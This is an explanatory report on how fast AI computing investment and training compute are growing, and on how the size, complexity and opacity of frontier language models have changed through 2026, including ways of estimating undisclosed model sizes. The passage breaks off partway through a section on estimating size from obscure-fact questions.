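# Growth in AI computing investment and model complexity, and whether the complexity trend could reverse

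## What do computing investment, model complexity and opacity mean?

Computing investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is the money that companies spend on the machinery for training and running AI models. Most of it is capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets: chips, servers, the buildings that house them and their power supply. This spending has grown very fast. Over the same years, the most capable models, known as frontier models, have become large neural networks that their makers can only partly explain and often do not describe in public. Spending, computation used, model size and how well people understand the models are separate things, and they have not always changed together. Leading models shrank for a time in 2023 and 2024 while spending kept rising.

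### Parameters, training and inference

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Google's *Neural networks*, part of an introductory course, includes a network small enough that its parameters can be counted by hand. It passes three input numbers to four units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds up the products, and adds another number called a bias. With three weights and a bias each, the four neurons have 16 parameters. A final unit combines their results in the same way, using four weights and a bias, which brings the total to 21 parameters. Running the network once takes 32 multiplications and additions.

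The 21 parameters start with random values, which a program then adjusts during training. The program gives the network an example with a known right answer and measures how far off the output is. It then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that error, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the error stops falling much. This procedure is called gradient descent, and deeplizard's *Neural Network Learnable Parameters* describes it as the way networks of any size learn their weights and biases.

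Language models learn from text in the same way. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the right answer at each point is the token that comes next. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and the parameters stay fixed during it. The model predicts a token, software adds it to the text, and the model predicts the next one. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) explains a chatbot's whole reply as this one step, repeated as the text grows. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning, before the answer. The extra computation this takes is called test-time compute, and it makes each answer cost more without adding parameters.

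Every parameter in the toy network takes part in every run, but many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into many sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which run for each token, or piece of text. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 61 layers, each with 384 experts plus one shared expert. For each token, a routing step picks six of the 384, and the shared expert always runs. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, for any one token (its active parameters). The arithmetic per token depends mostly on these active parameters, but a company serving the model needs enough memory for all 1.6 trillion because the next token may go to different experts.

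### Four measures of complexity

People who call a model complex usually mean that it has a lot of parameters. These can be counted in two ways, as the total or as only those active for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and runs 16 of its 896 experts per token, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Its total is 75 percent larger than V4-Pro's, but it has almost the same number of active parameters, at an estimated 50 billion.

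Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each operation is one FLOP. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two. As a rough illustration, the toy network has 16 weights and takes 32 operations to run, or two per weight. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as running, because working out the corrections takes about twice as much as the run itself. A common rule of thumb is therefore six operations per active parameter per token of training text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. This rough figure leaves out some of the calculation inside the model and all of the later rounds of training.

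The rule also shows why compute and model size don't always grow together. Doubling the training text doubles the compute but leaves the model the same size. For any fixed amount of compute, one split between model size and data gives the best model, and researchers call it compute-optimal. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

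A third measure is the number of parts in the system around the model. V4-Pro, for example, can request a tool by writing its name and input values in a format DeepSeek specifies; other software then runs the tool and returns the result as text. A product can also set several copies of a model to work on one task as separate agents. Such a system may become very hard to follow without gaining parameters. The number of parts can also fall. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined them into one model using a form of distillation. Developers more often use distillation to train a small model to imitate a larger one.

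The last measure is the length of the shortest description that would let somebody reproduce the model's behaviour accurately enough for the purpose at hand. The strict version in computer science is Kolmogorov complexity, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) defines as the length of the shortest program that produces a function. Nobody can compute that length, but the size of a compressed file containing the model gives an upper limit. DeepSeek stores V4-Pro's experts, which hold nearly all of its parameters, at four bits per parameter, so the limit for V4-Pro is about 800 gigabytes. The true figure could be far lower. A short description need not be readable, because compression removes whatever would help a reader.

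This measure can differ greatly from the parameter count, even in Google's toy network. Its neurons only multiply and add, so the whole network reduces to a single step in which the output is a constant plus each input times a fixed number. Four parameters could therefore replace the 21. Practical networks avoid this by putting a simple non-linear step between the layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

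Wilson's main example is a polynomial, and here the collapse comes from training. Take the curve

y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₅x¹⁵

which has 16 adjustable coefficients and can bend many times. Suppose the data lie on the straight line y = 1 + 2x. Plenty of wildly bending curves also pass through a handful of points on that line, so a good fit alone does not settle the matter. Wilson adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce. Each coefficient wⱼ costs γʲwⱼ², where γ is a number greater than 1, so that the same coefficient costs more on a higher power of x. With γ set to 2 for illustration, the straight line costs 1 + 8 = 9. A coefficient of only 0.1 on x¹⁵ would cost about 328. Training therefore leaves the fourteen higher coefficients at or close to zero, and what comes out is very nearly a line that two numbers describe.

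A penalised polynomial can still use its spare coefficients if they are needed to fit the data. Wilson compared a penalised 15th-order polynomial with a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, on three problems of differing difficulty and with varying amounts of data. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised version did as well as or better than both others in every case. He also fitted a 150th-order polynomial with such a penalty. It fitted both simple and complicated data reasonably well, yet could also match pure noise point for point. Its number of coefficients, which was the same each time, limited how complicated the fitted function could be but gave little indication of how complicated it actually was.

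Gradient descent seems to supply something similar to Wilson's hand-built preference for simple curves, even when nobody builds it in. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes fitting polynomials of rising degree to 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, with no penalty term. When the polynomial has barely enough coefficients to pass through every point, the result is erratic. With more coefficients, many more exact fits exist, some of them much better behaved, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest coefficients overall. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports the same kind of effect in neural networks with spare parameters. Training favours networks of low complexity by some measure, which researchers believe explains why such networks do well on new data. A large language model is still not simple, and it may need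 much of its size because human language is complex.

### Technical opacity and non-disclosure

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the phrase "black box" both to a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and to one that its owner keeps secret. Technical opacity means that no one, including the developer, can explain how a model reaches its outputs. Non-disclosure means that a developer chooses not to publish facts about a model, such as its size, data or training compute, and either can occur without the other.

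V4-Pro is technically opaque even though its parameters are public. It is an open-weight model, meaning anybody can download its parameters, and The Decoder reports that DeepSeek published it under the permissive MIT license. But access to all 1.6 trillion parameters doesn't explain what they do together. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's outputs by its internal workings, has found individual neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text. However, course notes from the University of New Mexico say that most neurons seem to take part in several features at once, and that researchers still largely cannot explain how particular abilities arise from particular parameter values. Even DeepSeek's engineers, who know the model best, don't fully understand its training. The error sometimes jumped suddenly during training, and they found two changes that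 kept it stable, but they describe why these changes work as an open question.

COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, shows that a model can be secret without being very complex. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces the formula for violent offences from the documentation of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS. The formula is a weighted sum of five inputs: age, age at first arrest, and scores for history of violence, for education and work, and for past noncompliance. Northpointe does not publish the weights, but anyone who had them could work out the sum on a pocket calculator.

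Rudin and colleagues would not call COMPAS simple, since it uses the answers to a 137-item questionnaire. They also found that scores from Broward County, Florida, do not fall linearly with age, although the documentation says they do. Outsiders had to infer this from scatter plots because the model is secret, and an earlier analysis by the news organisation ProPublica had assumed that the relationship was linear. Secrecy alone was therefore enough to mislead people about a model with five terms. Nor did the secrecy protect a more accurate model, since Rudin found that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending equally well.

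A company can disclose what it has kept secret whenever it likes. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, has both simplified and disclosed its scoring formula. It now adds up points for twelve criteria to produce a score from 100 to 999, so that people can check their own result. According to PwC Legal, the older method used about 250 data points, and the new one gives a person 264 points for having no payment problems. A frontier developer could publish its model's size and training data tomorrow, but that would not make the model explainable. Disclosure can also be partial. Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3's parameters but not its training data and methods.

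### What would count as slowing, levelling off or reversing

On any of these measures, a trend slows when the quantity still rises but by a smaller factor each year. It levels off when new frontier models have about the same value as the ones they replace, and it reverses when they have a lower value. The comparison has to be between frontier models because developers routinely sell small models alongside their large ones, and the release of another small model is not evidence about the trend.

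| Measure | Levelling off | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | New frontier models stay near the size of their predecessors | New frontier models have fewer parameters, with total and active counts considered separately |
| Training compute | The largest training runs repeat earlier totals | The largest runs use fewer FLOP than earlier ones |
| Parts in the system | Products use as many tools and agents per task as before | One model does alone what used to take several parts |
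| Shortest adequate description | Models improve while the best descriptions of them grow no longer | A shorter description covers a model of equal or greater ability |
| Technical opacity | Explanations cover as much of new models' behaviour as of older ones' | Explanations cover more of it |
| Non-disclosure | Developers publish as much about new models as about earlier ones | Developers publish more |

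Some of these changes would be hard to see. Where developers do not report training compute, Epoch AI estimates it. Our World in Data gives the margin of error as a factor of 3 in either direction for figures that Epoch AI rates "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". If a company cut its training compute to a tenth, a speculative estimate would still be compatible with no cut. The same ratings cover parameter counts, so non-disclosure can hide a reversal in size for some time. Changes in description length are hard to interpret for a different reason, because a compressed model file may get smaller when the compression method improves, even if the model is no simpler.

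The meaning of a fall in parameter count depends on what happens to the model's ability. Researchers relate the two using capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's test score, divided by the number that model actually has. If density rises, developers can get the same ability from a smaller model or more ability from a model of the same size.

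The common view that investment is making AI harder to understand depends on three claims: more money buys more computation, more computation produces larger models, and larger models are harder to understand. Each claim needs its own evidence because any one could be false even if the other two are true. Money can go into more expensive chips instead of more computation. Computation can go into training on more text or reasoning for longer at inference, without making the model larger. And a model can gain parameters while the function it has learned stays simple, as the polynomial does, though whether frontier language models ever behave that way is an empirical question.

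## How fast is investment in AI computing growing?

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are building much of the computing capacity for AI. Analysts call these four American companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Their capital expenditure between July and September 2026 was over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of company results. That quarter's spending equaled 84 percent of their total for 2024, which was therefore about $250 billion. The 2025 total was about $410 billion, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware, and the four plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Their spending therefore rose by about 64 percent in 2025 and will rise by about 78 percent in 2026 if they keep to those plans, which averages to growth of roughly 1.7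 times a year.

### The four companies' plans for 2026

Most of the plans grew during the year. The table's April column comes from Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI capex is booming* and the others from Fitzgerald, whose January figure for Microsoft is his own estimate. The totals are the sums of the rows.

| Planned for 2026 ($ billion) | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
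| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 630–660 or more | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The often-quoted figure of $725 billion is the top of the April range. By the end of September the four companies had spent over $515 billion, so they would have to spend another $205 billion in the last quarter to reach the bottom of the October range. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts their combined guidance for that quarter at $232 billion.

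Microsoft's planned capital expenditure fell from $190 billion to $170 billion, mostly because of an accounting change that Microsoft (2026) announced in July. Microsoft's capital expenditure includes finance leases but not operating leases. Finance leases are long leases that accountants treat as purchases, for example because they last for most of the building's useful life, while operating leases are treated as ordinary rent. Microsoft raised the useful life it assumes for its data centers from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as rent. The change lowered the plan to about $175 billion, and Microsoft said its investment expectations were otherwise unchanged. The plan fell by the remaining $5 billion in October because other firms were late in delivering computing capacity that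 Microsoft had contracted to use, as Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* explains.

Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as investment when the lease begins, whereas Meta (2026) counts the principal payments on its finance leases. According to Fitzgerald, Meta also owns only 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Its partners cover the other $33 billion or so.

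The choice of what to count affects the growth rate as well as the total. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle to the four and counts spending on property and equipment. It reports a rise of 118 percent, from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion, between the latest quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. Its year-earlier figure for five companies is lower than the $113 billion that Business Standard gives for four, probably mostly because of leases. Rises of 84 percent and 118 percent can therefore describe much the same building programme.

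### Wider counts and forecasts for 2027

TrendForce, a market research firm, expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are the big four, Oracle, and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The 2026 growth rate implies that they spent about $465 billion in 2025. TrendForce's figures for the big four probably differ from the totals given above, because subtracting those totals leaves about $55 billion for the other five in 2025 and $227 billion in 2026, and those five are unlikely to quadruple their spending in a year.

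Gartner, another research firm, has a much larger total because it counts AI infrastructure spending by all buyers worldwide. Business Standard reports Gartner's November forecast as $1.563 trillion in 2026 and $2.397 trillion in 2027. Many of these buyers are not among the nine companies TrendForce counts. The rocket company SpaceX, which now also builds AI data centers, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* from the Ukrainian outlet Finance.ua. A German investors' guide, *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), lists $38 billion for CoreWeave and $27 billion for Nebius, two newer companies that rent out AI computing.

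In another respect, Gartner's count is narrower, because it covers only AI, while capital expenditure includes other spending too. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to its other businesses, which include warehouses and shops. Adding the Gartner and TrendForce totals together would count the AI spending of the largest cloud companies twice.

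None of the four has published a figure for 2027. Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly", and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Microsoft expects its spending to speed up in the first half of the year, partly because the delayed capacity will arrive then, according to TMTPost's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend as much as $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

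If these forecasts are right, investment will grow more slowly in 2027 than in 2026. TrendForce expects growth of 60 percent in 2027, after 106 percent in 2026. A trillion dollars from the big four would be about 37 percent more than in 2026. Bank of America's upper figure would be about 59 percent more, if it covers the same companies. SpaceX is an exception, with plans to invest $278 billion, more than three times its 2026 figure. Forecasters have also been revising their estimates upwards, and TrendForce has raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50 percent to 60 percent. But PYMNTS cites a survey in which 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months.

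### Dearer parts and better chips

Some of the growth in spending comes from higher prices rather than more equipment. In April, Microsoft (2026) attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion spending plan to higher component prices. The plan was 61 percent above 2025 spending, which implies that Microsoft spent about $118 billion in 2025. Without the higher prices, the plan would have been $165 billion, an increase of only 40 percent, so prices accounted for about a third of the planned increase. Their share was larger in the spring quarter, when Microsoft's spending rose from $31.9 billion to $41 billion. The company had expected component prices to account for roughly $5 billion of that increase.

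Memory chips are a large part of the problem. Gartner says rising memory prices, which it calls "memflation", are pushing up the price of AI servers. When Meta raised its spending plan in April, it also cited higher component prices and extra data center costs. Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*, quotes no comparable dollar figure from Meta, so Microsoft's third may not hold for the other companies.

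Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. According to the estimates on its *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. Microsoft says its own Maia 200 chip gives 30 percent better performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in its data centers.

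Computation can get cheaper even as memory gets more expensive, because a new server that costs more than the one it replaces can still cost less per operation if it does enough additional work. Better software also raises output without new chips. Microsoft reported in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant's workloads since the start of the year. Capital expenditure can therefore grow faster than the amount of hardware but more slowly than the amount of computation.

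### How fast is computation itself growing?

Epoch AI estimates the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, across all buyers and uses. This total grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months, which is slower but still very fast. The estimates count only newly sold chips, and most chips sold in earlier quarters are presumably still running.

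Dividing 2.5 by the yearly gain in performance per dollar suggests that spending on AI chips should have grown by a factor of about 1.7 each year. The capital expenditure of the four companies grew at almost exactly that rate between 2024 and 2026. Some of this agreement must be luck, because Epoch AI adjusts for inflation and counts only chips, bought by any company, while capital expenditure also includes land, buildings and ordinary servers. Still, the agreement suggests that the spending figures are a reasonable guide to how fast purchases of AI chips are growing.

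Training compute has grown faster. For frontier language models it has increased 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI bases this on models that ranked in the top five, and puts the total increase at about 10,000 times. The cost of training has risen 3.5 times a year. Performance per dollar connects the two, since the compute a developer gets is the money spent multiplied by the operations each dollar buys:

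3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This is close to the measured factor of 5. It also gives a rough estimate of how much of the growth comes from higher spending. A factor of 3.5 is about 1.8 doublings and a factor of 1.49 is about 0.6, so higher spending accounts for around three quarters of the doublings in training compute at the frontier, and better chips account for the rest.

The check is rough because the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, and because a developer may rent its chips instead of buying them. The three numbers are also probably not fully independent. Few developers publish what a training run cost, so cost estimates are usually based on the hardware and time used, which also determine the compute.

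Training compute and chip sales cannot keep growing at these different rates forever. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5 times a year and the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5 times, the largest run's share of the new supply doubles each year. Eventually a single run would need more chips than anyone could deliver, so either growth in training compute must slow or growth in chip sales must speed up. That slowdown may already have begun, since a six-year average might not show a change in the last year or two.

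### The largest data centers

Epoch AI measures data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, and has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about two and a half times as many. The largest sites today draw close to a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a company can build a site of that size in about two years.

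DeepSeek V4-Pro's main training took about 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Colossus 2 could do the computation for that training in under five hours if all its chips ran at 40 percent of full speed. No developer would train the model that way, because the chips would spend too much time waiting for data from one another. Still, the comparison shows that the size of a data center doesn't indicate the size of the models inside it.

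Spending figures are no better a guide, because the companies use their machines for many things. Microsoft divides new capacity among its cloud customers, its own applications, research and development, and the replacement of old servers. About two thirds of its capital expenditure goes to shorter-lived equipment, mainly AI chips and general-purpose processors, which customers use for both AI and ordinary computing. Nearly 90 percent of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies. Revenue is an imperfect measure of computing use, but this share makes it unlikely that most of the infrastructure exists to train the next frontier model.

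Meta told investors in October that its Muse product takes a great deal of computing power to run and that it hopes to make the product more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Gartner attributes the worldwide rise in infrastructure spending to both training and running models. A company can also move chips from one kind of work to another. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, described its infrastructure as "pretty fungible", meaning that it can serve whichever model a customer chooses. A company might place the same order for chips to train one enormous model or to run a small one for many more people.

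## How has the size of leading models changed?

Leading language models grew about 15,000-fold in five years, from the 117 million parameters of OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 to the roughly 1.8 trillion that outside analysts attribute to GPT-4, released in 2023. The best models of 2024 were probably several times smaller than GPT-4. Open-weight models have grown quickly since then, and Kimi K3 now has about one and a half times GPT-4's estimated parameter count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so evidence of the recent trend comes from open-weight models and estimates.

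Most of the table's figures up to mid-2024 come from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an issue of Epoch AI's newsletter. "All" in the fourth column means the model uses every parameter for every token.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | All | Published |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | All | Published |
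| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | Not published | Estimated |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 200 billion | Not published | Estimated |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | about 400 billion | Not published | Estimated |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | All | Published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Published |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Published |
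| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Published |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 50 billion (estimated) | Published |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | Published |

Anyone can check an open-weight model's parameter count against the size of its download. Ergo's largest download is 2.22 terabytes, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, and its format stores each parameter in two bytes. It therefore holds about 1.11 trillion parameters, which agrees with the announced total. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, which cannot be checked this way.

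The table leaves out some larger figures because they are unconfirmed and have no first-hand source. These include Elon Musk's figures for the size of rival companies' models and a claim that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters.

### Growth, decline and recovery

GPT-3 was about 1,500 times as large as GPT-1 and appeared two years later, so size grew by a factor of 39 a year. GPT-4 was about ten times as large as GPT-3 and appeared two years and nine months later, a factor of 2.3 a year. Growth had therefore slowed a great deal before model sizes began to decline.

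Models whose sizes are known also show the decline. In December 2024, the two best open-weight models on an index that combines many tests were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Erdil notes that both did better overall than the original GPT-4. Even if GPT-4 was half the size that analysts suppose, they have only a small fraction of its parameters. Developers had good reason to shrink their models once millions of people were using them, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

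Open-weight models have since grown again. DeepSeek's flagship grew by a factor of 2.4 in sixteen months, and Moonshot's by a factor of 2.8 in a year. The French company Mistral went from 123 billion parameters to about a trillion in a little over two years, and released the larger model's weights in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Neither that model nor Ergo is close to Kimi K3 in size. Several companies have settled at about a trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 may turn out to be an outlier.

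Open-weight models have more than recovered from the decline in total parameters, but their active parameters, the ones used for each token, are still far fewer than in the dense models of 2024. Llama 3.1 405B used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, whereas the mixture-of-experts models in the table use between 32 and 55 billion. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer than a third as many for each token. Active counts have been rising gradually. From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, the active count grew by a factor of about 1.6, while the total grew by a factor of 2.8.

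### Why estimates of growth disagree

The Cyprus Mail reports that Omdia, a market research firm, found that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. At 5 percent a year, models would grow about 28 percent in five years. Moonshot's Kimi K3, however, was 180 percent larger than the model the company had released a year before. Both figures can be right because the second compares only Moonshot's models.

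Omdia seems to compare the largest models of each year. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* describes the finding as about the "largest frontier AI models". Omdia had said earlier that the biggest models had not grown since January 2021. That month, Google researchers presented Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, so it is probably Omdia's starting point. Switch Transformer was a research model, while outside developers were then building on GPT-3, which was about a ninth of the size.

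The choice of starting model changes the answer enormously, as does the choice of where to stop:

| From | To | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | None | 0% |
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.75 times | 11% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.6 times | 14% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 16 times | about 57% |
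| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 2.4 times | about 90% |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 times | 180% |

Omdia published its estimate in the spring of 2026, before Kimi K3 appeared, so the first row is closest to its comparison. Its 5 percent figure reasonably describes how slowly the record for total parameters has risen, but it is a poor guide to the size of the models people actually use. Those models were far below the record in 2021, probably caught up with it when GPT-4 came out in 2023, and were well below it again in 2024.

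Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell attributes much of the slowdown to agents, which get some of their performance from tools that run on cheap ordinary processors instead of AI chips. This may help explain why developers have not rushed to build larger models recently, but it cannot explain why the slowdown began in 2021, when language models rarely used tools.

Missing data is a further problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that published parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years. This probably understates the real growth, according to the report, because several of the models that took the most computation to train have no published size. The survey also lists xAI's Grok 4 as having nearly 90 times as many parameters as OLMo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion. That implies almost 2.9 trillion parameters for Grok 4. If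 the figure is right, Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model of 2026, only matched the size of a closed model released a year earlier.

### The models people download

Downloads from Hugging Face, where developers share open-weight models, show the sizes of the models that people run themselves. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. Fewer than a quarter of the models had a recorded size, so the researchers estimated the sizes of most of the others from their files.

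The mean size of a downloaded model rose about 24-fold, from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few very large models can produce this pattern on their own. If 98 of every 100 downloads were of models with 400 million parameters and the other two were of models with a trillion, the mean would be 20.4 billion, but the median would still be 400 million.

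Something close to this seems to have happened. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, accounted for 2.8 percent of downloads of models created in the last year of the study, enough to add almost 19 billion parameters to the mean size of those downloads. The study's figure for 2025 covers a slightly different set of downloads, so the comparison is approximate, but DeepSeek-R1 alone could account for most of the increase.

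Longpre and colleagues also found that the mean size of newly created models was higher than that of downloaded ones and was rising faster. They conclude that developers are scaling up faster than most users can follow. Half of all downloads in 2025 were still of models with fewer than about 400 million parameters. This seems to conflict with another Omdia finding, that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters are increasingly replacing those with about 100 million as the typical "small" model. However, many of these smaller downloaded models were built for sorting text, recognising images or similar work rather than as chatbots, and Omdia may not count them. The download figures also leave out everyone who uses a large model through a company's website or app, so they are weak evidence about the frontier.

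### Estimating size from price and speed

The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are based on how fast the companies' servers produced text and how much the companies charged for it. Speed is evidence of size because a chip must read a model's active parameters from memory for each token it produces. Nvidia's H200 chip can read about 4.8 terabytes a second. For a model with 100 billion active parameters of one byte each, the chip must read 100 gigabytes per token, so it can produce at most 48 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 96 for a model half the size.

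Companies have ways around this limit. They can split a model across several chips, which makes it faster, but the chips then spend part of their time exchanging results, so each token costs more. They can also serve many users each time they read the parameters, which makes each token cheaper but slows down individual answers. Each combination of model and chip therefore has a minimum cost per token at each speed, and that minimum is lower for smaller models. An outsider who knows a model's speed and price can use them to infer its size.

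Erdil applied this reasoning to OpenAI's models as of late 2024. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most 55 tokens a second and cost $30, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. He then calculated the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on H200 chips at $3 an hour. A model about an eighth of GPT-4's size best matched GPT-4o's speed and price. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, and he settled on about 200 billion but warned that the true size could easily be half or twice that.

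The evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is smaller than GPT-4 is weaker. Sonnet produced about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million tokens, and Erdil thought a very well-optimised system might just break even running GPT-4 at that speed and price. He concluded Sonnet was smaller mainly because he assumed Anthropic charged well above its costs. He also noted that Sonnet hardly slowed down when given very long texts. He called his figure of 400 billion parameters a guess.

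Both estimates start from GPT-4's size, which is itself an estimate. They also assume the smaller model has the same proportions as GPT-4. If OpenAI divided GPT-4o into more experts and used fewer of them at a time, it could have a much larger total size and still be as fast and cheap.

Ergo shows how far the method can go wrong if its assumptions about design and hardware are out of date. Ergo's output costs $3 per million tokens and arrives at about 400 tokens a second, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). That is much faster and cheaper than GPT-4o was in 2024, even though Ergo has more than five times as many parameters as GPT-4o is estimated to have. Only 55 billion of Ergo's parameters are active, and Amazon runs it on its own newer chips. With another Amazon chip added, the same model produces about 2,200 tokens a second, so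 someone who knew only the two speeds might well conclude that they came from models of very different sizes.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, estimates a model's size from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. Li reasons that a model can work out the answer to a logic puzzle but must have stored the founding year of a minor university. Picking one year out of the roughly 500 between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits of information, and earlier experiments suggest that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A larger model therefore has room for more obscure facts, and its score should indicate roughly how large it is. Models of the same size scored about the same whether they came out in 2023 or 2026, so Li can use a single formula for all of them.

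The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from famous facts to very obscure ones. An AI model wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones such as "Who composed the ballet *Giselle*?" Another 557 come from the public database Wikidata and ask, for instance, when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. A further 345 name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one paper, colleague or employer. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from other sources.

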